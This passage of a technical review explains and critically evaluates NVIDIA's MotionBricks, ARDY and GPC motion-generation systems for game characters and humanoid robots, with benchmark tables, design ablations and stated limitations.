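| Conditional In-betweening | 2.4 | 1.594 | 16.88 | 18 | 7.8 | 87.7% | 1.83 |
| Two-stage Transformers | 2.6 | 1.643 | 38.39 | 38 | 10.2 | 85.7% | 2.18 |
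| Delta-interpolator | 3.4 | 1.774 | 24.92 | 28 | 13.0 | 81.9% | 1.92 |
| CondMDI | 33.2 | 1.213 | 16.19 | 12 | 14.3 | 61.3% | 3.13 |
| MMM | 18.1 | 1.544 | 5.40 | 5 | 37.7 | 34.8% | 3.19 |
| CLoSD planner | 15.3 | 1.292 | 14.03 | 15 | 12.9 | 75.7% | 2.90 |
| MotionBricks | 2 | 1.054 | 3.38 | 3 | 7.6 | 99.6% | 4.06 |

FID, or Fréchet Inception Distance, measures how much the generated movements as a group differ from real ones, so lower is better. "Reached target" means the root ended up within 5 centimetres and 15 degrees of the target. The ratings come from 40 people, including artists and engineers, who watched the results of three methods side by side. They picked MotionBricks as best in 86.5% of the trials in which it appeared, while no other method got above 20%.

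MotionBricks is the only one of the seven methods that is fast, accurate and reasonably natural at once, and the difference in viewers' ratings is large enough to be convincing. Three of the older methods are nearly as fast, but they produce shaky movement with a lot of foot sliding, which viewers disliked. The diffusion methods produce better-looking movement than those three, but they take longer and often miss the target.

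MotionBricks' output is still less realistic than real motion capture. Its feet slide by about 3 millimetres a frame while touching the ground, nearly four times as much as in the recordings. Over half a second of contact, that adds up to 4.5 centimetres. Its FID is 12% lower than the best rival setting's but almost fifty times that of real recordings. Even when the character reaches its target, its hands and feet may be out of place. On average, the joint furthest from its target position was 7.6 centimetres off, which could leave a hand visibly short of a ledge.

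### Smaller datasets

On the smaller datasets, the advantage is less consistent:

| Dataset | Hours | Training clips | Reached target: MotionBricks | Reached target: best rival | Largest joint error: MotionBricks (cm) | Largest joint error: best rival (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 700 | 315,162 | 99.6% | 87.7% | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| Part of the full dataset | 140 | 62,132 | 99.6% | 83.5% | 8.7 | 9.1 |
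| HumanML3D | 28.6 | 23,206 | 98.9% | 92.6% | 14.1 | 9.0 |
| LaFAN1-G1 | 4.6 | 2,362 | 61.1% | 50.7% | 17.9 | 17.8 |

MotionBricks had the best FID and came closest to the target position on all four datasets. But on HumanML3D, Conditional In-betweening matched the target pose more accurately, and MMM had slightly less foot sliding. The paper's claim that MotionBricks performs consistently better on all datasets is therefore a little too strong.

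The result for LaFAN1-G1 suggests that the method needs a lot of data, although the robot's different skeleton may also have made the task harder. But increasing the data from 140 to 700 hours reduced the largest joint error by only about a centimetre and left the success rate unchanged.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers kept the rivals' original training settings, which may not be ideal for a dataset of this size. More importantly, they did not run the same tests on motion matching or an animation graph, the methods MotionBricks is supposed to replace. A well-made animation graph plays clips that animators have checked by hand, so it may well look better than MotionBricks in the situations they designed it for.

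The best evidence on that question is a demonstration in the game engine Unreal Engine 5. The project's web page, NVIDIA's *Scalable Real-Time Motions with Modular Latent Generative Model and Smart Primitives* (2026), includes an uncut recording of 2 minutes and 40 seconds in which a character walks in various styles, vaults, climbs, sits and picks up a sword. According to NVIDIA, neural networks generated every movement, without blending or hand-made transitions. The program still has a small state machine, with one state for getting around, one for interacting with objects and one for falling. Three states instead of 5,000 is a big simplification, but the demonstration is also much smaller than a commercial game.

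### Which parts of the design matter

The researchers tested the multi-head tokenizer most thoroughly, comparing it with a single-codebook version while varying the number of possible codes from a thousand to a billion. The single-codebook version soon stopped improving. The multi-head version reproduced movement more accurately as the number of codes grew, though keyframe errors rose slightly at the upper end.

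In another test, the researchers kept the number of possible codes at about a million, varied the number of codebooks, and deliberately corrupted some tokens. Errors made the movement less coherent over time when each codebook had too many entries, and the poses became less accurate when it had too few. They recommend 128 to 256 entries per codebook. For the total number of combinations, they suggest one to ten million in one part of the paper and about a billion in another.

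The experiments do not show how much each of the other ideas contributes. MMM lacks the multiple codebooks, the separation of path and pose, and the stage-by-stage generation, so any of these differences could explain its poor accuracy. The tests with stretched paths show that separating path and pose helps with editing, but not that it improves the movement the model generates before editing.

When MotionBricks replanned after every frame, its movement was slightly shakier and less accurate than when it waited for several frames. The diffusion methods became smoother when they replanned that often. The researchers suspect that MotionBricks keeps generating the beginning of a transition and never gets far enough for the new style to develop. They recommend replanning every 3 to 9 frames, or immediately when the command changes. A player who constantly moves the stick could therefore see worse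 movement than in the standard tests.

Training on the full dataset took 32 Nvidia H100 graphics processors, which are designed for data centres, about 7 days for the tokenizer, 3 for the root module and 7 for the pose module. The total was roughly 540 processor-days. Using fewer processors took longer and gave slightly worse measurements, but the researchers saw only minor differences in the movement. A studio that uses the finished model does not have to repeat this training.

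### What MotionBricks cannot do

MotionBricks can only generate movement reasonably similar to its training data. Most clips show people walking, running or otherwise getting around, and some actions hardly appear. Wang and colleagues mention that the dataset has only one clip of somebody vaulting over an obstacle half a metre high. The dataset has no finger movements and no data on how objects move when people handle them. It also lacks continuous information about the ground, which limits how well the system can handle uneven terrain.

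The networks don't receive any information about the surrounding scene either. A smart object specifies where the character should put its hands, but if there is a table between the character and the target, the generated path may go straight through it. The developer has to place the keyframes to avoid this. Smart objects also depend on the exact positions that a game engine stores for everything in its world. A real robot would have to estimate those positions with cameras and other sensors, so the researchers could not use smart objects on the G1. Unlike ARDY, MotionBricks doesn't accept typed instructions.

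Adapting the movement to another body can introduce further errors. The characters in the Unreal demonstration have different proportions from the skeleton used in training, so the engine converts each pose while the game is running. The researchers describe this conversion as fast but low in quality. Converting poses in advance gives better results but can take months of adjustment.

The output is also kinematic, meaning that it describes movement but not the forces behind it. Most of it looks physically plausible because the networks learned from the movements of real people. But nothing in the system checks that the character could keep its balance, that its feet have enough grip or that its muscles are strong enough. An arm can even pass through the body, which is harmless on a screen but could make a robot hit itself.

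## How does ARDY turn typed instructions into movement?

ARDY (autoregressive diffusion with hybrid representation) generates a character's movement from a typed description, about two seconds at a time. When the user changes the description, ARDY starts a new stretch from the character's current pose. The user can also set targets, such as a point on the floor for the character to reach or a position for one hand. In *ARDY*, Zhao, Petrovich and colleagues (2026) report that generating each stretch takes an average of 33 milliseconds on an RTX 4090 graphics card.

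### Whole clips and continuous movement

Diffusion models already follow text well, but most produce a whole clip at once. *Kimodo* (Rempe, Petrovich and colleagues, 2026) describes an Nvidia model of this kind, which makes clips of up to 10 seconds. It normally uses 100 denoising steps and takes 2 to 5 seconds per clip on an RTX 3090. An animator can wait that long, but in a game, a new instruction halfway through a clip would make the rest of it useless, and the character would have nothing to do until the next clip was ready.

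Earlier interactive models are faster because they generate movement in short pieces, but they use very little context. DiP, the closest rival, receives the last second of movement and generates the next two. Suppose the instruction is to walk, pick something up and walk on. A second of walking looks much the same before and after the pick-up, so DiP can't determine from it whether the pick-up has happened, and may skip or repeat it. DiP also only takes targets for the next two seconds, so it can't account for a point the character must reach in ten seconds, even if the character should start turning towards it now.

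### Plain numbers for the root, a code for the body

ARDY describes the root in each frame with five numbers: three for its position and two for the cosine and sine of the direction it faces. The position is in the scene's fixed coordinates, so when a user picks a spot on the floor, the program can insert that spot directly into the motion. If the model predicted speeds instead, the program would have to add them up to find the position, and small errors would accumulate.

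Describing the body takes far more numbers. The rotations, positions, velocities and foot contacts of a 27-joint skeleton add up to 325 numbers per frame, or 1,300 for four frames. An encoder compresses each group of four frames into a latent code of 128 numbers, which makes the motion easier for the diffusion model to generate.

To test this choice, the researchers trained a version that used plain numbers for the body too. Its average error for hand and foot positions was 13 centimetres, compared with 2.5 for the original, and it followed text less closely. Only its joint rotations were more accurate. The researchers suspect that so many numbers are hard to learn when the model has only a few denoising steps.

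The decoder receives the root's path as velocities. Foot sliding depends on how far the body moves between frames, not on where the body is in the room. When the researchers gave the decoder scene coordinates instead, foot sliding increased by about 15%.

### How text and targets enter the model

A text encoder built on Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, turns the user's sentence into a single token. ARDY learned what such tokens mean for movement from recordings with written descriptions, which a language model had paraphrased to cover more ways of saying the same thing. Each call to the model then has this form:

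next C tokens = model(text, last H tokens, targets for the next C + F tokens)

In the main version, C is 10, which gives 40 frames, or two seconds at 20 frames a second. H is the length of the history, and F is how far the targets extend past the stretch the model is generating.

The program handles targets for the root and the body differently. For the root, it overwrites the noisy values m with the target values g:

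m′ = (1 − v) · m + v · g

Here v is 1 for each number that the user has fixed and 0 for the rest. A hand position doesn't correspond to any particular number in the code, so the program can't do the same for the body. Instead, it passes body targets to the network as extra input, in ordinary coordinates. Targets beyond the current stretch become separate tokens.

Each denoising step has two stages. One transformer estimates the clean path of the root, and a second estimates the body's movement given that path. The program then adds back a smaller amount of noise and repeats both stages, so the path can still change to suit the body. Kimodo uses the same arrangement. A version of ARDY that predicted path and body together missed its waypoints by 16.4 centimetres on average, compared with 2.4 for the two-stage version. The single-stage version followed text equally well, and its feet didn't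 slide any more than the two-stage version's, so the two stages mainly help with hitting targets.

The length of the history can vary because the researchers varied it during training. They used clips of up to 10 seconds and randomly chose which two seconds of each clip the model had to generate, so 0 to 8 seconds of motion came before them. A long history helps with instructions that have several parts, but a short one lets the character adapt faster to a new prompt. According to the guide to the released code, NVIDIA's *ARDY*, the interactive demo defaults to the shortest setting, a fifth of a second. Users have to raise it to get the longer memory that sets ARDY apart from DiP.

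### From walking to sitting

Suppose a character is walking, and the user wants it to sit down at a spot that it should reach in three seconds.

1. The user replaces "A person walks forward" with "A person walks to a chair and sits down", and the text encoder produces a new token. The user also places a waypoint on the floor, 60 frames ahead.
2. The program detects the change and plans a replacement for the frames it has not yet shown. A frame lasts 50 milliseconds, so the fast version of ARDY, with four denoising steps, finishes before the next one is due. The ten-step version takes 63 milliseconds, so the program plays one more old frame to cover the delay.
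3. The program shifts the coordinates so that the character's latest position is at the origin, as in training, and supplies the recent movement as history.
4. The next 40 frames start as noise. The waypoint lies beyond them, so it enters as a separate token, but it already influences the direction of the first steps.
5. The model removes the noise in four or ten steps, estimating the root and then the body each time. The decoder produces the frames, and the program moves them back to the right place in the scene.
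6. When these frames are running out, the program generates the next stretch. The waypoint is now about a second away and falls within it, so the program writes its coordinates into the root's path at every denoising step.

The waypoint fixes only a place on the floor and a time. ARDY receives no information about the chair, so the character could sit at the wrong height or facing the wrong way. The user can prevent this by adding a keyframe of the whole body in a seated pose. The prompt's wording also matters, because a new prompt takes effect immediately. The character might start sitting before reaching the waypoint if the prompt is "A person sits down".

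### Results on Bones Rigplay

Bones Rigplay is the 700-hour motion capture collection that Nvidia also used for MotionBricks. Zhao and colleagues held back a tenth of the clips for testing, and these clips showed only types of action absent from the training clips.

| Measure | Real recordings | ARDY, 10 steps | ARDY, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-precision: how often the right description is among the three best matches | 76.6% | 65.5% | 64.4% |
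| FID: difference between generated and real movements as groups | 0 | 0.027 | 0.034 |
| Foot sliding: average speed of feet near the ground (m/s) | 0.255 | 0.264 | 0.230 |
| Average error, hand and foot positions (cm) | – | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Average error, hand and foot rotations (degrees) | – | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Average error, full-body keyframes (cm) | – | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Average error, paths (cm) | – | 1.5 | 2.8 |
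| Average error, waypoints (cm) | – | 2.4 | 2.7 |

For R-precision, a separate network picks the match from about 5,000 samples, so 65% is a good score. Four steps work nearly as well as ten, and using a hundred improves the results little. With a single step, the character misses its targets by about a metre.

The foot-sliding figures are less informative than they seem. Even feet in real recordings slide at 25 centimetres a second by this measure, probably because it counts every foot close to the ground, including one about to lift off. Rempe and colleagues counted only feet labelled as in contact with the ground and got 2.2 centimetres a second for real recordings.

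These tests only compare versions of ARDY with each other. Rempe and colleagues ran a similar test on Kimodo, which scored 71.9% for R-precision against 75.6% for real recordings. The two teams may have used different matching networks, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But Kimodo came within 4 points of the real recordings and ARDY within 11, which suggests that ARDY gives up some accuracy in following text in exchange for speed.

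ARDY's two versions involve a similar trade-off. The one that generates only 8 frames at a time switches to a new action faster, but its R-precision is lower, at 56.7%. Nvidia has released both.

### Results on HumanML3D

To compare ARDY with other methods, the researchers retrained it on HumanML3D, a public collection of about 30 hours of motion. The collection has 14,616 motions and 44,970 descriptions, according to *Back to Raw Motion* (2026). The researchers left out one subset because its recordings had severe flaws.

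The first rival, MaskControl, generates whole clips and specialises in accurate joint positions. It can also optimise a finished clip by repeatedly adjusting it to bring the joints closer to their targets. The second, DiP, is the planner from CLoSD that also appeared in the MotionBricks tests. All times are for an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor.

| Test | Method | R-precision | FID | Frames with foot sliding | Average target error (cm) | Time (s) |
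|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets at any frame | MaskControl | 0.760 | 0.050 | 7.3% | 46.2 | 0.46 |
| | ARDY | 0.729 | 0.044 | 6.3% | 4.2 | 0.15 |
| Same, with optimisation | MaskControl | 0.758 | 0.047 | 7.9% | 0.45 | 68.65 |
| | ARDY | 0.721 | 0.088 | 5.9% | 0.30 | 9.25 |
| A target every 2 seconds | DiP | 0.609 | 0.967 | 12.3% | 9.2 | 0.15 |
| | ARDY | 0.690 | 0.092 | 7.1% | 2.5 | 0.15 |
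| One target after 9 seconds | DiP | 0.599 | 1.453 | 11.1% | 17.6 | 0.15 |
| | ARDY | 0.684 | 0.100 | 7.6% | 2.9 | 0.15 |

R-precision is easier here because there are only 32 descriptions to choose from. The foot-sliding measure usually counts frames in which a foot less than 5 centimetres above the ground moves more than 2.5 centimetres, according to *Coordinating Multiple Conditions for Trajectory-Controlled Human Motion Generation* (2026).

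ARDY clearly beats DiP. The test with one distant target is a little unfair to DiP, which can't plan that far ahead, but ARDY is also much better with a target every two seconds. In 240 side-by-side comparisons using distant targets, people preferred ARDY's motion quality 66% of the time and DiP's 9% of the time, and the rest were ties.

The comparison with MaskControl is less clear. Without optimisation, MaskControl misses its targets by almost half a metre, too far for precise control. With optimisation, both methods are accurate to within half a centimetre, but neither is fast enough for interactive use. ARDY's time of 0.15 seconds is the same in three tests, so it probably covers one two-second stretch of motion, while MaskControl's 0.46 seconds covers a whole clip. If so, ARDY would take about 0.75 seconds to generate a ten-second clip, longer than MaskControl, although the character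 could start moving after 0.15 seconds.

MaskControl's higher R-precision isn't strong evidence that it follows text better, because its score is also higher than that of the real recordings, 0.739. In *DiMo* (2026), two other models scored above real recordings on this measure, yet human raters more often thought the real recordings matched the text. HumanML3D no longer separates the best models well, which is why Zhao and colleagues did their detailed tests on Bones Rigplay.

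### ARDY and MotionBricks

An ARDY user can make a character wave by typing "A person waves", whereas a MotionBricks developer has to supply a waving pose. ARDY also accepts targets up to 10 seconds ahead, compared with about 2 for MotionBricks. But every ARDY target has a fixed time, so ARDY can't allow more time for a target that is impossible to reach by then, as MotionBricks can.

MotionBricks is much faster than ARDY. On an RTX 4090, the released version of MotionBricks takes 2.5 milliseconds per request, according to figures Maier reported, and ARDY's four-step version takes 33. Both produce at most about two seconds of movement per request, so ARDY takes roughly 13 times as long. The ratio is approximate because the MotionBricks figure leaves out the final decoding. ARDY's text encoder also uses about 14 GB of graphics memory, more than half the card's total. The encoder can run on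 the computer's main processor instead, but then each new prompt takes longer to process.

The published figures can't show which model produces better movement. Both models beat DiP, but on different tasks. Both teams used the same collection, but Wang and colleagues tested MotionBricks on filling gaps between poses, at 30 frames a second and with different test clips. The two papers also calculate FID with different networks, so ARDY's 0.027 and MotionBricks' 1.054 are on unrelated scales. Zhao and colleagues report the average target error, while Wang and colleagues report the error of the worst joint.

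### Known failures

Zhao and colleagues report that the feet sometimes slide and the body sometimes jitters, which they attribute to the model's lack of physics. The released code includes a correction step that reduces sliding, but it is off by default in the interactive demo because it is slow. The researchers also consider the method inefficient for very long sequences, since the model each time has to process all the past frames it is given.

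The model card, NVIDIA's *ARDY* (2026), adds that the movement does not always follow the prompt. ARDY works best for walking and similar movement, gestures, combat, dancing and everyday activities, and it cannot produce some other types of action. Each trained model works with only one skeleton, and none can produce cartoon-style movement. *Dancing Stick Figures* (2026) describes a dataset for training video models. ARDY generated the dataset's movements from 143 prompts, and the paper warns that the data inherit ARDY's capabilities and biases.

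## How does GPC learn to control a simulated body?

GPC (Generative Pretrained Controllers) practises recorded human movements in a physics simulator until it can reproduce them, then learns which movements usually follow from a given position. It outputs commands for the joints, and the simulator calculates whether the body stays upright, whereas characters in MotionBricks and ARDY can't lose their balance because those systems output poses. *GPC* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trains the controller on about 680 hours of motion capture and adapts it to tasks such as walking to a target and jumping between platforms, all in simulation.

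iXBT calls GPC "generative predictive control", but that is the name of an unrelated method. *Inference-Time Enhancement of Generative Robot Policies via Predictive World Modeling* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses the name for a method that improves a finished robot controller by predicting the results of its proposed actions.

### Joint commands instead of poses

The main simulated body is 1.85 metres tall and has 23 rigid parts. Its 22 joints each turn about three axes, so GPC has to control 66 angles. At every control step it outputs a target for each of them, and a simple rule pulls the joint towards that target like a damped spring:

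torque = k · (target angle − current angle) − d · (speed of rotation)

Here k sets the stiffness of the spring and d sets the damping. The joint may not reach its target because the leg it moves is heavy or the foot has slipped.

For decades, researchers wrote controllers like this by hand, usually for one kind of movement such as walking or running. The results could be good, but each new skill took a lot of work. In 2018, GPC co-author Xue Bin Peng and his colleagues introduced DeepMimic, in which a controller learns to imitate a recorded movement by trial and error. Later systems used the same approach to train one controller on dozens of hours of recordings.

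A tracking controller still needs a motion to follow, and a separate model that generates poses may produce movements the body can't carry out. GPC avoids this by generating short codes that the controller has already learned to turn into joint commands.

### From recordings to practice

Motion clips don't contain joint commands, so researchers can't train a controller simply by showing it the right answers. They use reinforcement learning instead. The controller receives the body's current state and some upcoming frames from a recording, tries a set of commands, and gets a score for how closely the result matches:

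reward = 0.5 · position + 0.3 · rotation + 0.2 · root height + 0.1 · joint velocity + 0.1 · rotation speed

Each term is larger when the simulated body is closer to the recording. Training aims to maximise the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward at the next step, and γ is 0.99. A reward 100 steps ahead therefore counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. This gives the controller a reason to depart from the recording briefly if doing so prevents a fall. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limits how far each update can change the controller, because a large change could ruin skills it has already learned.

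The main dataset has about 343,000 clips from Bones Studio, which also supplied the recordings for MotionBricks and ARDY. The clips range from everyday walking to acrobatics and average 200 frames. During training, the program regularly checks which clips the controller fails to follow and selects those more often. Shi and colleagues trained the controller on this dataset using 24 Nvidia A100 processors.

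### A code for each piece of movement

The tracking controller has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder looks at seven frames of the recording, between 1 and 25 frames ahead, which covers a little under a second. It summarises them in 40 numbers and rounds each one:

code = round(4 · tanh(z))

Here z is the encoder's original number, and tanh squeezes it to between −1 and 1. The formula always gives a whole number from −4 to 4. For example, a z of 0.6 becomes 2. Each of the code's 40 numbers can take nine values, so there are 9⁴⁰, or about 10³⁸, possible codes.

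This method is called finite scalar quantization. MotionBricks learns lists of entries and picks the closest entry, whereas GPC's nine levels are fixed in advance. A learned list can contain many entries the network never uses, and researchers often need extra training tricks to prevent that.

The decoder receives the code and the body's current state and outputs the 66 joint targets. The encoder doesn't receive the state, so the code can describe only the intended movement. The decoder has to compute the joint targets that will produce that movement from the body's current state.

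Similar movements tend to get similar codes. The researchers averaged the codes for each clip and found the clip with the closest average. The two clips showed the same type of movement, out of eight types, 72% of the time. Blending the codes for punching and kicking made the character do both at once.

To test the design, Shi and colleagues compared several tracking controllers on Bones and on AMASS, a public collection of which they used about 40 hours:

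| Controller | Clips followed, Bones | Average joint error, Bones (mm) | Clips followed, AMASS | Average joint error, AMASS (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | 99.98% | 25.6 | 99.59% | 30.3 |
| Learned codebook | 99.94% | 37.9 | 99.30% | 59.3 |
| GPC | 99.98% | 34.9 | 99.51% | 44.4 |
| GPC, encoder trained only on poses | 99.03% | 78.3 | – | – |

The 99.98% success rate highlighted in the paper's abstract comes from a fairly easy test. The controller passes if its joints are within half a metre of the recording on average, which rules out most falls but not clumsy movement. The AMASS clips came from the training set, and the researchers don't mention setting any Bones clips aside. The figure therefore shows that one network can learn a very large set of movements, but doesn't show whether it can follow ones it hasn't practised. It also applies only when there is a recording to follow.

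The joint errors are more useful. Rounding adds about a centimetre of error on Bones, which seems acceptable because it produces codes that another network can learn to generate. The bottom row is the best evidence for training the encoder in the simulator. Training it only to describe poses more than doubled the error, so a code that describes a movement well isn't necessarily good for controlling a body.

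### Choosing what to do next

To act without a recording, GPC needs another source of codes. A transformer learns to supply them from pairs consisting of a body state and the code that the encoder produced for it. Predicting 40 separate numbers would be slow, so the researchers combine them in groups of five. Each group becomes one token with 9⁵, or 59,049, possible values, and a complete code has eight tokens. The model gives it the probability

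p(c | s) = p(c₁ | s) · p(c₂ | s, c₁) · … · p(c₈ | s, c₁, …, c₇)

where s is the body's state, c is the whole code and c₁ to c₈ are its tokens. Training minimises −log p(c | s) for the encoder's codes, which makes those codes more probable. This part is ordinary imitation, because the encoder has provided the answers that the recordings lacked.

Once trained, the program picks each token at random from the most likely options, which together make up 90% of the probability. The same standing pose can therefore lead to a jump in one run and a dance or a roll in another.

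In GPC, next-token prediction produces eight tokens that all describe the same control step, whereas a chatbot's tokens follow one another through a text. At the next step, the transformer starts again from the body's new state, with no record of its earlier tokens. The movement stays coherent because the state includes velocities and each code reflects most of a second of intended movement. But if a routine passes through the same pose twice, GPC has no information about which part comes next.

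Starting afresh also helps after a push, because the next code already takes the body's new position into account and there is no old plan to abandon.

The group size is a compromise between speed and model size. According to *Physical AI*, controllers that generate actions as tokens become slower as the number of tokens grows. GPC ran at 25 steps a second with 40 separate tokens and 93 with eight. Groups of eight numbers would have reduced the count to five tokens, but would have required a vocabulary of 43 million and about 44 billion parameters to handle it.

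Smaller groups produced smoother movement that stayed closer to the recordings. Shi and colleagues chose groups of five because the results were more varied and, in their judgement, looked best. They didn't ask independent viewers, so the case for this setting is weaker than the case for training the encoder in the simulator.

### What happens after a push

The researchers also let GPC move freely for 20 seconds at a time, running it 32 times from each of 15 starting poses. In some tests, they pushed the character partway through. They compared GPC with a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a generative model that uses continuous codes instead of tokens. Both models built on a tracking controller trained on AMASS.

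| Test | Upright at the end: GPC | Upright at the end: CVAE |
|---|---|---|
| No push | 82.1% | 79.4% |
| Moderate push (2.4 m/s) | 68.1% | 44.4% |
| Strong push (9.8 m/s) | 52.5% | 3.1% |

A character counted as "upright" if its root was more than half a metre above the ground at the end, so it could fall and still pass if it got up again. GPC's characters often got back up, while the CVAE's rarely did. Training included no special reward for recovering, so the skill probably comes from recordings of people rolling and getting up from the floor.

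The large difference after a strong push is the most convincing result in the paper. Even without a push, nearly a fifth of GPC's characters ended up low to the ground. Some may have been crawling or sitting, which the test can't distinguish from a fall. GPC's characters also moved their feet more jerkily than the CVAE's did, especially after a push, although quick steps to regain balance may explain part of that.

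### Learning to walk to a target

Left to itself, GPC moves about without any purpose. To give it a task, the researchers freeze the trained networks and add small adjustable parts, a method they call Conditional Low-rank Adaptation (CoLA). An ordinary layer of the transformer multiplies its input x by a table of weights, W₀. With CoLA, the output becomes, apart from a scaling factor,

W₀x + m · B(γ(c) · Ax + β(c))

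A reduces the input to 64 numbers, and B expands it again. Two small networks turn the task information c, such as the target's location, into the adjustments γ and β. The learned value m controls the size of the change. Only the added parts learn the new task, and they increase the number of parameters by less than 1%.

For walking to a target, training works like this:

1. The program picks a random spot on the floor and gives its position relative to the body.
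2. The adapted transformer chooses eight tokens. It can only use tokens from the options that the original, frozen transformer considers most likely.
3. The frozen decoder turns the code into joint targets, and the simulator moves the body.
4. The character earns a reward of 1 if it is within half a metre of the spot. Otherwise, the reward is e^(−0.42d), where d is the distance in metres. That gives 0.12 at five metres and 0.66 at one metre.
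5. PPO adjusts the added parts. The spot moves every six to eight seconds, so the character has to keep changing direction.

The reward doesn't depend on walking naturally, so a controller trained from scratch might learn to reach the spot by hopping or flailing. Restricting the tokens keeps GPC close to movements in its training data. When the researchers narrowed the choice from the top 90% of the probability to the top 50%, GPC learned faster but reached a lower final reward, presumably because the restriction also ruled out useful movements.

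The test covered 256 episodes:

| Method | Reached target | Average final distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| MaskedMimic | 89.9% | 0.44 |
| CVAE | 93.9% | 0.41 |
| GPC | 94.2% | 0.37 |

GPC's success rate is higher than the CVAE's by less than one episode out of 256, so the two are effectively tied. MaskedMimic, an earlier Nvidia controller that fills in the rest of a movement from partial instructions, had no extra training for this task. The researchers also gave it targets at a fixed root height, whereas root height varies in a real walk. They attribute its lower score mostly to this mismatch.

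GPC produces more varied movement than the CVAE. In the researchers' examples, GPC's characters take different routes to the same target, while the CVAE's repeat almost the same movement. This variety would help when animating a crowd in a game. The difference comes partly from how the researchers used the two models, since GPC samples its codes at random and the CVAE's task controller selects them directly.

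### Other tasks and styles

Shi and colleagues adapted GPC to four more tasks. In one, the character follows a joystick that sets its speed and the direction it faces. In another, it follows a path and can see the next five seconds of the route. The other two add obstacles and a map of the surrounding terrain. In one of these, the character has to cross platforms 0.7 to 1.7 metres apart, and in the other it has to duck and crawl under barriers.

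For the obstacle tasks, the researchers added parkour and other recordings to the pretraining data. The reward still depended only on the distance to the target, so they didn't need separate rewards for jumping and crawling. Their pictures show successful attempts, but the researchers don't report how often the character got across the platforms or under the barriers.

The researchers also tried to control the style of movement. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained the adapted model on a single 20-second recording of somebody walking in a crouch. The character then usually stayed low while carrying out its task. Its average total reward was 143, which is 38% lower than the 230 for a version without the crouching example. That is a substantial drop, though the researchers call the results comparable. Some loss is to be expected, since people also move more slowly in a crouch.

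### Is it the start of a foundation model?

Nvidia describes GPC as "the start of a foundation model for motor control". A foundation model is a large model that developers train once on broad data, then use for many purposes. Ming-Yu Liu, who leads Nvidia's work on world models, said in the company's SIGGRAPH keynote that such a model is defined by "its capability to consume enormous amounts of diverse data". He also emphasised that Nvidia's Cosmos model uses one network for different tasks and works with several kinds of machine.

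GPC partly fits that description. Its 680 hours of recordings are a lot for physics-based character control. The researchers say earlier controllers with discrete codes used around 20 hours. The same pretrained network can also support several tasks, but all five involve reaching a place or moving in a given direction, and each needs its own round of reinforcement learning.

Other controllers need less retraining. NVIDIA's *unified whole body control for physically simulated humanoids* shows one model, MaskedMimic, following a joystick, walking along a path and interacting with objects. Tinman Lab's *the physics of learning to move* uses the term "behavior foundation models" for controllers that users can prompt to perform any behaviour within what they have learned. By that standard, GPC is currently a less flexible approach.

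The researchers used one simulated humanoid for Bones and another for AMASS and trained a separate controller for each, so the experiments don't show any transfer between bodies. Digital Citizen suggests that a system like GPC could later adapt to different robots, but nobody has tested this with GPC. GPC's decoder outputs commands for one set of joints, so a robot with different joints would need at least a new decoder.

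There is no evidence yet that GPC improves steadily with more data or a larger network. That kind of improvement is a large part of what made language models so useful. GPC's joint error is lower on Bones than on the much smaller AMASS, but the bodies and clips also differ, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of more data. *Humanoid Generative Pre-Training for Zero-Shot Motion Tracking* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further in this direction, increasing both the data and the model size for Humanoid-GPT, a tracking controller trained on 2 billion frames, compared with roughly 70 million in GPC's Bones clips.

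Shi and colleagues also didn't train a controller from scratch on the same tasks, so it is unclear how much practice the pretraining saves. Nor did they compare CoLA with retraining the whole transformer, which might give better results but require more computation.

GPC doesn't yet handle objects or typed instructions, which the researchers leave to future work. They also didn't run GPC on a real robot. The simulator gives the controller the exact height of the body and the speed of every part, whereas a robot has to estimate them from its sensors. Nvidia's description is reasonable as a statement of what it hopes to build, but the experiments so far support the narrower claim that GPC is a reusable controller for moving a simulated human body around and is unusually good at getting up after a fall.

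## Do these motions work on a real robot?

MotionBricks has driven a real humanoid robot through walking, running, crouching and crawling, but Nvidia hasn't published how often the robot succeeded or fell. Wang and colleagues ran the model on a Unitree G1, using a second program called SONIC to turn the generated poses into motor commands, and they show the results in pictures and video. The evidence for SONIC is better, since it completed 123 of 124 recorded movements on a G1 in a separate test. Of the other two movement systems, ARDY has appeared only on a simulated G1, and GPC only on simulated human bodies.

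### Fitting human movement to the G1

The G1 has 29 motorised joints, and its limbs differ from a person's in length and range of movement. Researchers therefore have to convert recordings of people to fit the robot's body before using them, a step called retargeting. A retargeting program looks for joint angles that put the robot's hands, feet and other body parts in roughly the right places.

Before training, Wang and colleagues converted their whole motion collection to fit the G1's body, using a modified version of an existing program, General Motion Retargeting. The robot's version of MotionBricks therefore generates poses for that body directly. It has the same design and training settings as the version that drives the on-screen character, and GamesBeat reported that the same model drives both. But the two versions learned from different skeletons, so their trained weights are presumably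 different.

The conversion introduced some errors, which Wang and colleagues considered acceptable because the dataset is so large. One common error is a foot that slides when it should stay still. *Fast Motion Retargeting Pipeline for Scalable Humanoid Robot Learning* (2026) describes an extra step that removes this sliding by enforcing contact with the ground. Training controllers on the corrected motions reduced their average position error from 103 to 87 millimetres, but slightly increased the error on a second measure of position, from 29 to 31 millimetres.

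### From joystick to motor

Suppose an operator pushes a joystick to make the robot creep forward.

1. The program turns the command into a target pose, as it does in a game.
2. MotionBricks generates up to about two seconds of movement leading to that pose. This takes 5 milliseconds on a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that the robot carries.
3. The software converts the movement from 30 to 50 poses a second and blends it with the previous plan over 160 milliseconds.
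4. Fifty times a second, SONIC compares the plan with the robot's sensor readings and chooses a target angle for each joint.
5. A simple controller at each joint sets the torque, using the same kind of spring rule as GPC's simulated body. The software sends targets to the joints 500 times a second.

The details of steps 3 and 5 come from *SONIC* (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which used an earlier pose generator. Wang and colleagues describe their own robot setup only briefly and may have changed some of these settings.

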